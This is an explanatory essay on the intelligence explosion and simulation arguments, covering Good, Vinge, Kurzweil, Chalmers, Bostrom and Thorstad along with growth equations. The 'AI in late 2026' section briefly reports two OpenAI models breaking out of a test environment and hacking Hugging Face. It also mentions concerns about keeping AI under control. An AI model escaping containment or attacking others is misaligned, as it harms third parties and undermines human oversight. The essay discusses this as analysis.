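# The Singularity and the Simulation Argument as Reasons to Take AI Seriously

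## What the two arguments say and where they came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence passes our own and change becomes too fast for anyone to predict. The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we live inside a computer simulation. People have long used the reasoning behind both ideas to argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could matter far more than an ordinary technology.

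The argument for the singularity starts from the fact that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that was better than people at every kind of intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a machine better than itself, which could then design a better one still. If each machine builds a better successor, and the steps are neither too small nor too slow, machine intelligence soon far exceeds human intelligence. Writers call this runaway growth an intelligence explosion, and they call the loop that drives it recursive self-improvement. AI that only helps human designers build better AI already forms part of this loop.

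The simulation argument assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and that a civilization much more advanced than ours could run great numbers of ancestor simulations, meaning simulations of its own past detailed enough for the people in them to have experiences. If even a small share of civilizations did this, simulated people with lives like ours would far outnumber people in the original histories, and anyone who could not tell which group they belonged to should think they were probably simulated. So at least one of three propositions is true: almost no civilization at our level becomes that advanced, almost none that does wants to run such simulations, or we are almost certainly in one. The argument does not show which is true, and only the third is the simulation hypothesis.

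### From Turing to Kurzweil

The mathematician Alan Turing gave an early version of the first idea in a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He described ways computers might learn and improve. He thought a thinking machine would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, credits the more specific mechanism to the statistician I. J. Good, who described it in 1959 and later named it the "intelligence explosion".

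The name comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", observed that machine design is one of those activities, and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, which later writers often leave out when they quote the passage. Good also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Much of the paper is about the brain, because he believed that a designer would first have to understand human thought better. He expected the first machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and declined to guess the principles behind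 later ones, since machines would design those.

That refusal to guess became central to the idea for Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who introduced the term "singularity" for it in a 1983 opinion article. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had earlier recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology approaching some "essential singularity" in human history, though Vinge suspected that von Neumann meant ordinary progress. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) compared the arrival of superhuman intelligence with the arrival of humans. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, while people run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would bring us to a point where "our models must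 be discarded". Vinge listed AI as one route to that point, along with computer networks that become superhumanly intelligent, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Based largely on the trend in computer hardware, he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, based his argument on the trend of technological progress itself. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he held that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so progress keeps accelerating. His main evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed a thousand dollars bought. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. From patterns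 like this, he concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate. According to the critical essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has since predicted that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that merging with machines will increase our intelligence a billionfold by 2045.

### Three meanings of one word

I. J. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil were describing different things. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the discussion into three schools and identified a modest claim and a strong claim for each.

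In Good's sense, the singularity is runaway self-improvement. The modest claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this feedback works like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement causing, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

In Vinge's sense, the singularity is a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Human brains have produced all our progress so far, and a future produced by smarter minds would differ in kind. In the strong version, that future is wholly unpredictable. Anyone who could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves could play chess as well as Deep Blue. Similarly, anyone who could predict a superhuman mind's decisions on any other matter would have to be as capable as that mind in that matter.

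Kurzweil had steadily accelerating technology in mind. He argued that change builds on change, so people are wrong to expect the next decades to bring roughly as much of it as the last. The strong form of this argument claims that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when particular inventions will arrive.

The modest claims support one another, but the strong ones, as Yudkowsky pointed out, are incompatible. Forecasting the year 2099 by extending today's hardware curve past the arrival of superhuman AI contradicts the horizon claim, because it assumes we can predict what happens after that point. It also contradicts the explosion claim, because designers who think at the speed of transistors would not keep to the pace set by human designers. Kurzweil rejected the strong horizon claim and thought that we can say meaningful things about life afterwards. The claims also need different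 evidence. A smooth trend in chip prices does not show that AI can improve AI, and a slowdown in chip progress would not refute Good's argument, which never relied on it.

Mathematicians use "singularity" more strictly, for a quantity that reaches infinity at a finite date. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described how computer speed could do this, and Chalmers (2010) retells his argument in *The Singularity*. Suppose computer speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are themselves computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the designers now work twice as fast, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physics rules out infinite speed, and Ord (2026), who works with equations of this kind in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field expects the real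 process to reach infinity. Chalmers, a philosopher, reserves "singularity" for Good's mechanism, whether or not anything goes to infinity.

### A forecast and a conclusion about ourselves

The simulation argument is newer than the singularity argument and has a single author, the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He wrote a first version in 2001 and published the argument in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003). He took his estimates of future computing power from writers on nanotechnology and robotics. By those estimates, a computer with the mass of a large planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its power for one second. The rest of the argument consists of a short piece of probability theory and a principle for how people should divide their belief among the possibilities when they cannot tell which of several observers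 they are.

AI plays different parts in the two arguments. Good predicted what machines would do, and such predictions can be wrong, as his date was. Bostrom's argument implies nothing about when machines will overtake people or how they will behave afterwards. He concluded that we cannot consistently hold three beliefs: that civilizations like ours often survive to become very advanced, that a fair number of these run ancestor simulations, and that we are not in such a simulation. He noted that the argument works equally well if the necessary technology is hundreds of thousands of years away.

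The two arguments also depend on different assumptions about machines. An intelligence explosion requires only that machines perform well enough. Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour for this purpose, arguing that machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had any inner life. The simulation argument fails unless simulated people have experiences, because nobody could turn out to be a simulated person without them.

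The two arguments are still connected. An intelligence explosion would be one fast way to get the computing power that Bostrom assumed. He wrote that if our descendants started running ancestor simulations, that would be strong evidence against his first two propositions, leaving the third. The philosopher Barry Dainton discussed the connection in a symposium on Chalmers's paper. According to Awret's *Introduction* (2012), Dainton concluded that the chance that we already live in a virtual world may be rather higher than it seems. Bostrom thought that even if we are simulated, ordinary scientific study of the world we see remains the best guide to how it works, and that we should go on making plans for tomorrow.

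### Credence, prior and expected value

Neither argument yields certainty about the future or our situation, so people discuss them in terms of credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. A prior is the credence somebody holds before seeing a new piece of evidence. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose an engineer is in charge of an old dam. Of every 1,000 dams of this type, 20 fail within ten years, so her prior that this one will fail is 0.02. A failure would cost $500 million, and a repair that rules it out costs $20 million. The expected cost of leaving the dam alone is 0.02 times $500 million, or $10 million, which is less than the cost of the repair. Then she finds a crack. Twelve of the 20 dams that fail show such a crack beforehand, but so do 98 of the 980 that hold. Of the 110 dams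 with a crack, 12 fail, so her credence should now be about 0.11, and the expected cost of doing nothing is about $55 million. The repair is now worth paying for, although the dam will most likely hold.

Chalmers similarly writes that even a small chance of a singularity would make it worth thinking about how to influence the outcome. He put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat above one half. Bostrom suggested dividing one's credence roughly evenly among his three propositions, which gives the simulation hypothesis about one third. Neither had a record like the engineer's 1,000 dams, so their priors rest on judgement, and reasonable people start from very different ones. A prior of exactly 0 is a special case because no evidence can change it. According to a Gizmodo article about Good, he gave the existence of God a small positive probability for this reason, so that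 he could still learn from new data.

### What "speculative" can mean

Good put "Speculations" in his title, and Chalmers conceded that his own discussion was bound to be speculative. Chalmers suspected that the subject's speculative character had kept academics away from it. He therefore wrote the argument out as premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise they deny and what they must accept as a result. This works only if the objection is also specific, and "speculative" can mean at least five different objections.

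One problem is that intelligence, a key term, has no definition. The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on machines being able to have more or less of it, and Chalmers simply assumed a measure that applies to any system. Ord notes that recent mathematical work often tracks the computing efficiency of AI instead, because intelligence is still so hard to measure.

Another complaint is that each argument relies on a premise that lacks evidence. Bostrom took it "as a given" that a suitable computer program would be conscious, but acknowledged that not everyone agrees. Good's argument depends on a smarter machine being enough better at designing machines to keep the series going. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander, one of the commentators on Chalmers, expected diminishing returns at that step.

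Sometimes the objection is that no observation could count against the claim. This is a serious objection to the simulation hypothesis, since Bostrom allowed that the simulators could edit the memory of anyone who noticed a flaw, or rewind the simulation a few seconds and try again. It is much weaker against the singularity, because Vinge described what failure would look like. Hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and machines would never "wake up".

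A long series of steps weakens an argument even when each step looks sound. If each of five steps deserves a credence of 0.8, given the ones before it, the credence left for the conclusion is only about 0.33. A critic can make this objection without refuting any single step, but must show that the argument needs all of them.

The last complaint, that forecasters extend trends beyond the data, applies most to Kurzweil. He knew that every method of making computers faster eventually reaches a limit, and he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019. His curve continues only because he assumed that a new method would take over each time, as new methods had before. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't extend a trend, so the complaint doesn't apply to it.

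### AI in late 2026

Parts of the old scenarios have come true. Today's leading systems are vast artificial neural networks, as Good expected, and they do intellectual work that the best human minds had tried and failed to do. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). Alpöge had not yet written it up as a paper, but with his announcement he released millions of lines of code to verify it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI also does some of the work of improving AI. Ord lists systems that have found better training methods, helped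 to write the code for new models and run experiments on them. Keeping such systems under control, the subject of Good's proviso, has become a practical problem. In July two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "We're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In September the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, together with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, still treated the intelligence explosion as a future event. They warned that automating AI research could set one off and urged governments to act, according to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026). The two statements can be reconciled, because AI that helps to build AI already exists and Altman was applying the word to that.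 Nobody has yet seen a series of machines design their own successors without people, each much better than the last, and nobody has run an ancestor simulation.

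## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

I. J. Good put his argument into a few sentences, which makes it hard to say exactly where a doubter should object. In 2010 Chalmers rebuilt it around three levels of machine. By "AI" he meant an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argued in three steps:

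1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after AI arrives, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after AI+ arrives, there will be AI++.

Chalmers deliberately kept the time scales loose. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, although he thought years a reasonable guess for the later steps. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually bring superintelligence anyway. In a 2012 response to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years. That might produce people at the level of AI+, but the gain would be far smaller than the gap between a mouse and a human.

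Every step also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers kept the definition this narrow because the conclusion would be almost trivial if "defeater" covered everything that could prevent a singularity. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational, where someone could build the next system but nobody wants to, or somebody prevents it. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters the most likely. He discussed with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the government might block AI for fear of an explosion. They agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to develop it first. An AI+ might also choose not to create a successor,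 since it could be intelligent enough to see that doing so was against its own interests.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz thought human extinction was more likely than a singularity. In *The Singularity, Again*, Richard Brown describes their seminar with Chalmers and recalls that Prinz's scenarios included a pandemic, an alien attack and a depressed teenager with a miniature nuclear weapon. If Prinz is right, a singularity is less likely to happen, but all three premises still stand, because they only describe what happens if no such disaster intervenes.

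### From human level to beyond it

Chalmers gave two arguments for expecting human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people are steadily getting better at simulating biological machines. They should therefore eventually be able to emulate a brain, which means simulating it closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster.

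In their commentary, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined a weakness in the evolutionary argument. Intelligence might be so hard to evolve that it appears almost nowhere in the universe. Any observers who did evolve would still find that evolution had succeeded in their case, so our existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. The separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses is better evidence, but Chalmers accepted enough of the objection to rest the premise mainly on emulation and give evolution a secondary role.

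Arkady Plotnitsky, who works in cultural studies, doubted that anyone could emulate something as complex as a brain. Chalmers replied with a rough estimate that allowed until the end of this century to simulate individual cells and their connections, another century for any structure this left out, and one more for the body and its surroundings. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued on mathematical grounds that an ordinary computer cannot create a system of a more powerful computational class, so ordinary AI could never lead to AI++. Chalmers replied that a more intelligent system need not belong to a more powerful class. If human brains are in the same class as ordinary computers, so are the brains of mice and of Einstein, and nobody has shown that Einstein was near the highest intelligence possible within that class.

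In 2010, Chalmers believed that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Sixteen years later, AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it reached that level through machine learning, without an emulated brain. People can still argue about whether such a system matches an average human in everything that counts as intelligence, but the case for expecting AI no longer depends on guesses about brain simulation two centuries from now.

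Machine learning also helps with the next step, from AI to AI+. Chalmers called a method of producing intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't either, past a certain point, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain. Machine learning is extendible, because designers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit, but getting from human level to slightly above it takes only a small extension. Anyone who rejects this step has to believe that progress stops almost exactly at human level, and there is no obvious reason why it would.

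Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, accused him of extrapolating from the growth of computing power. Pigliucci wrote that extrapolation is a bad way to predict unless we understand the underlying causes, and that we don't understand those of intelligence. Brown, who had been at the same event, replied in *The Singularity, Again* that the argument does not depend on extrapolation. The written version supports Brown, because in it Chalmers called software the main bottleneck and said that hardware trends were a poor guide. Pigliucci's objection therefore does not refute any of the three premises, although his remark about not understanding intelligence is harder to dismiss.

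### The proportionality thesis

Most of the serious dispute is about the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers supported this step with a more exact version of Good's reasoning. He argued that if the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its builder, it should be able to build a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. He suggested defining superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times, so that repeated gains would eventually reach it.

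The steps stay the same size only if an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. Suppose that the first gain is 10% and each later gain is a fixed fraction of the one before it.

| Each gain compared with the last | Successive gains | Total, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
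| Equal | 10%, 10%, 10%, … | No limit; passes 100 after 49 generations |
| 98% as large | 10%, 9.8%, 9.6%, … | Levels off at about 130 |
| 90% as large | 10%, 9%, 8.1%, … | Levels off at about 2.65 |
| Half as large | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, … | Levels off at about 1.21 |

If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, infinitely many generations achieve about as much as two generations of steady 10% gains. Even if each gain is 90% of the last, the machines never become three times as intelligent as they were at the start. But the thesis doesn't have to be exactly true. If each gain is 98% of the last, the machines still become more than 100 times as intelligent as they were at the start. Chalmers added that the thesis needs to hold for only one type of system, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

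The arithmetic doesn't determine how long a generation lasts. To justify "soon after", Chalmers also assumed that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than our brains. A system with much lower overall intelligence than a human could start the series if it was good enough at designing better systems.

Chalmers thought proportionality could fail if intelligence has a ceiling, if returns diminish, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. He thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought us close to a ceiling. A design process that improves step by step could get stuck where every small change makes things worse, but designers can also leap to a quite different design. He took diminishing returns more seriously, but argued that even small differences in people's design ability seem to produce large differences in what they design. His example was Alan Turing,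 who gave us the computer when an average person would have designed nothing important.

David Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this example is far too little evidence for such a general thesis. Turing worked when computing was new, and early improvements in a field tend to be the easiest, so his success doesn't show that gains stay proportionate later. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they could not have designed a computer. Stating the thesis purely in terms of design ability doesn't fix the example, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. These are good objections, and they leave the proportionality thesis with very little evidence, but they don't show that it is false.

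Chalmers had already conceded in 2012 that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ was possible. McDermott had pointed out that a series of ever-smaller increases can approach a limit, and Chalmers replied that his definitions rule out such a series, since each new system must beat its creator by at least a fixed amount. That reply keeps the argument valid, but McDermott can still deny that each system will be able to build such a successor. Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on it.

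Chalmers also relayed a parody of the argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher is better at teaching than any existing teacher, and training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers and set off a "teaching explosion". He thought that proportionality probably fails in this case, because the capacity of the pupils' brains limits what better teaching can achieve. Unlike a teacher, a designer of machines can rebuild the learner.

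Chalmers had a fallback argument in case diminishing returns do set in. A being that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond us, even if none of its individual thoughts were cleverer than theirs. He suggested that the gap between us and such a being would be at least "human to dog", if not "human to mouse". Speed and numbers could therefore bring about something close to a singularity even after gains in intelligence had levelled off.

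### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom dropped the series of generations in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and described the process as a rate:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of this quality-weighted effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Doubling optimization power or halving recalcitrance doubles the rate at which intelligence increases.

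Once a machine helps to design its successors, its own intelligence adds to the optimization power. If that power doubles whenever intelligence doubles, and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, though possibly at a modest rate. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, the two effects cancel out and growth is linear. Bostrom considered a case where recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so each improvement makes the next one easier. By Thorstad's figures, intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Ord has since shown that growth to infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time needed for each round of improvement would have to shrink rapidly towards zero.

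Bostrom gave five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Three are that engineers could quickly improve the first brain emulation, feed a machine more knowledge, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason why any of them should cause sustained rapid growth. The other two are that a single software insight might be enough, and that machines might become good enough at general reasoning to work on improving themselves. Thorstad dismisses both as restating the hope behind the intelligence explosion without evidence. He was right about the single insight, but his dismissal of the other reason is less convincing now that AI systems do part of the work of improving AI, though that alone does not show that recalcitrance is low.

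Bostrom based his case for falling recalcitrance on history. He supposed that the capacity of computer systems had doubled about every 18 months while the effort to improve them stayed roughly constant. If the same effort doubles a system's capacity each time, each doubling adds twice as many units as the last, so the effort per unit halves. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Sustaining Moore's law, a doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, took 18 times as much research per doubling in 2014 as in 1971. He concludes that recalcitrance was rising, in which case Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth.

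The eighteenfold rise in research effort weakens the argument less than Thorstad believes. It measures the effort needed for each doubling, whereas Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit. At the historical rate, a doubling in 2014 added more than a million times as many transistors as one in 1971, for 18 times the research, so recalcitrance measured per transistor fell enormously. Thorstad's stronger objection is that a system's intelligence does not rise in proportion to the number of its transistors. If he is right, we can learn little from the history of chips about how hard it is to make machines more intelligent.

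### Whether the growth would last

In his general case, Thorstad grants for the sake of argument the early premises that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level of it. He doubts that their intelligence would then grow quickly for long enough to far exceed ours.

Thorstad starts with the burden of proof. He calls a claim extraordinary if it deserves a low prior, which means it needs strong evidence before anyone should give it much credence. Showing that fast growth is physically possible, or offering a few considerations that suggest it, is not enough. He stresses how fast the growth would have to be. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Rapid growth also tends to end. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and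 a well-known model published in 1960 predicted that it would reach infinity in 2026. Thorstad cites projections that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

This burden falls more heavily on Bostrom than on Chalmers. A hundredfold rise over three decades would satisfy Chalmers's loose "soon after", and it requires growth of only about 17% a year, with no approach to infinity. Good may have needed even less. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel argue that his idea had more to do with how an explosion begins than with how far it goes. On their reading, he meant that a human-level machine would probably soon become significantly more than human. Someone who defends only that much can accept many of Thorstad's doubts about the long run, but cannot also claim that machines will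 surpass humans by as much as humans surpass mice. Loosemore and Goertzel themselves expected machines at least a hundred times as intelligent as people.

Thorstad's next reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He argues that putting machines in charge of the research would not help much, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them. This is evidence against the proportionality thesis but does not refute it. Chips kept improving while research on them became less productive, because companies kept adding researchers, and in an intelligence explosion each generation of machines would add more research effort. The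 outcome depends on whether that effort grows fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already allow for declining productivity.

Thorstad adds that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a program as much as they like but can't speed up the last tenth, the program will never run more than ten times faster. Somebody also still has to mine materials, build chip factories and generate electricity. A good designer might escape the tenfold limit by finding a way to do without the program's slow part, but it is harder to do without a factory. The laws of physics also set limits. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them into a chip makes it harder to cool.

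Chalmers could count shortages of energy and factories as situational defeaters, and then no such shortage would refute the premise that AI+ will lead to AI++ absent defeaters. But if ordinary shortages count as defeaters, "absent defeaters" describes a world unlike ours, and we learn less from the conclusion about what will happen. He admitted that the line between a capacity blocked by circumstances and a missing capacity is blurry. He also expected foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. Any explosion must end somewhere because of physical limits, but it wouldn't necessarily end close to the human level.

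Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would believe. He also cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration.

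This objection depends on the scale. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points and then another 400, its odds against a fixed opponent rise tenfold each time, so its progress is linear in rating but exponential in odds. Chalmers anticipated this problem. He wrote that if the argument for AI++ works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. He asked only for a measure close enough to our intuitions that a high score would mean what we expect. Thorstad can fairly reply that nobody has supplied such a measure.

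Thorstad's reasons show that the step from AI+ to AI++ needs evidence about how improvement behaves over many rounds, which neither Chalmers nor Bostrom provided. They don't support his claim that it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false, and elsewhere he says that they only place a burden on its advocates.

### What would explode

It is unclear what a 10% gain in intelligence would be without an agreed measure of it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills over some range of tasks, given its initial knowledge, the amount of experience it has had and how hard it is to generalize from that experience. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is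 more intelligent. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a system with unlimited practice can become very good at a task without being able to handle anything new.

By this definition, machines that only practised more could become steadily better at designing machines without becoming more intelligent, though their effect on the world might be just as great. A figure such as "100 times human intelligence" would also depend on the choice of tasks. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word.

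Thorstad suggests that Chollet's measure, together with the puzzle test Chollet built for it, might give the singularity hypothesis a definite meaning. But in a remark that Simon Willison posted on his blog in 2025, Chollet called the test's first version the simplest possible test of the ability to cope with unfamiliar problems, and said that failing it meant having almost none of that ability. Passing such a simple test can show that a machine has some of the ability, but not that it has 100 times as much as another machine.

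Other critics doubt that there is a single thing to measure. At the seminar Brown attended, the philosopher Ned Block suggested that human intelligence might be a "bag of tricks", in which case getting better at one trick might not improve the others. Daniel Dennett complained that any measure people devised would be too centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something we care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously.

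Chalmers gave a more thorough answer in the 2010 paper, where he restated the argument without the word "intelligence". The new version requires some ability, G, that we can give to machines to a greater degree than we have it ourselves. Each increase in G must also bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with more G. The argument also requires a second ability, H, that we care about and that rises to any level we like once G is high enough. G might be skill at programming, and H some kind of reasoning. H can grow much more slowly than G. If a hundredfold gain in H takes a thousandfold gain in G, and each generation has 10% more G than the last, the series needs 73 generations instead of the 49 it would need if H grew as fast as G.

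This version largely answers Block, because one trick is enough if it improves itself and the abilities we care about improve with it. It also keeps design ability separate from intelligence, as Thorstad wanted. But it still assumes proportionality, which is now part of the definition of G, and it raises the further question of which abilities would rise with G. Chalmers thought the ability to do science was more likely to rise with G than the capacity for happiness was. Machines good at design might still be able to create happy machines, if they chose to.

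It is even harder to say what is exploding because a gain in speed is not easy to separate from a gain in intelligence, as the AI researcher Marcus Hutter pointed out in his commentary. Chalmers agreed, and was content to let people stipulate whether being faster counts as being more intelligent. Hutter also asked whether anyone could observe an explosion from the inside, since the inhabitants of a world where everything sped up equally might notice nothing. Chalmers expected that some processes would keep their old pace, giving the inhabitants a basis for comparison, and that better algorithms would bring changes in kind that they could hardly miss. For machines that build machines, the natural candidate for G is skill at AI research, which is much narrower than intelligence and which researchers can test directly.

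## The mathematics of self-improving AI

AI that does AI research improves at a rate that depends on how good it already is. The simplest equation for this feedback loop is

dA/dt = k × A^p

where A measures the AI's capability, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and ^ means "to the power of". The growth exponent, p, determines how much each gain speeds up the next one. When A doubles, the speed of improvement goes up by a factor of 2^p.

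If p is 0, better AI improves no faster than worse AI, and A rises in a straight line. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement, and A grows exponentially, by the same percentage in every period. Chalmers's proportionality thesis describes this case if every generation takes equally long. If p is above 1, the percentage keeps rising. The table shows how A grows if it starts at 1 and its initial growth rate is 100% per unit of time.

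| p | Type of growth | A at time 2 | A at time 3 | A at time 3.9 | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 3 | 4 | 4.9 | Never |
| ½ | Quadratic | 4 | 6.3 | 8.7 | Never |
| 1 | Exponential | 7.4 | 20 | 49 | Never |
| 1¼ | Singular | 16 | 256 | 2,560,000 | At time 4 |
| 2 | Singular | – | – | – | At time 1 |

At time 2, the system with p = 1¼ is only about twice as capable as the one that grows exponentially. At time 3.9, it is more than 50,000 times as capable. Each of its doublings takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings occur before time 4.

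The roboticist Hans Moravec derived similar equations by asking what would happen to Moore's law if computers did the research. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), he assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as it had in the past. If computers add knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, speed reaches infinity at a finite date. He thought his starting assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. But when he weakened it, speed still reached infinity at a finite date unless it rose no faster than knowledge itself.

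In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), he showed, to his surprise, that any exponent p above 1 is enough for A to reach infinity in a finite time. In the units of the table, that time is 1/(p − 1), which is 10 if p is 1.1 and 100 if p is 1.01. If p is exactly 1, A keeps growing but never reaches infinity.

The outcome therefore depends on what determines p. In a message quoted in the mailing-list exchange *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999), the programmer Hal Finney doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and also losses from the difficulty of coordinating ever more computers and people. The person replying to him complained more broadly that such exercises "try to reinvent fifty years of economic research".

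### Jones's model of research

Economists did have a model with both of Finney's effects in it. Charles Jones had published it in 1995, to explain how research makes a whole economy more productive. Its central equation is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in one another's way. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast. The exponent β, above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of technology reduces the growth rate a given team can achieve by about 29%.

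With a fixed number of researchers, p is 1 − β, which is below 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones attributed its past exponential growth to exponential growth in the number of researchers. Technology grows at a steady percentage rate when L^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, so its growth rate is λ/β times that of the number of researchers. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, this ratio is 1.5. If the number of researchers doubles every six years, technology doubles every four.

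This ratio is r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times technology doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, so people can estimate it from past growth in research effort and technology.

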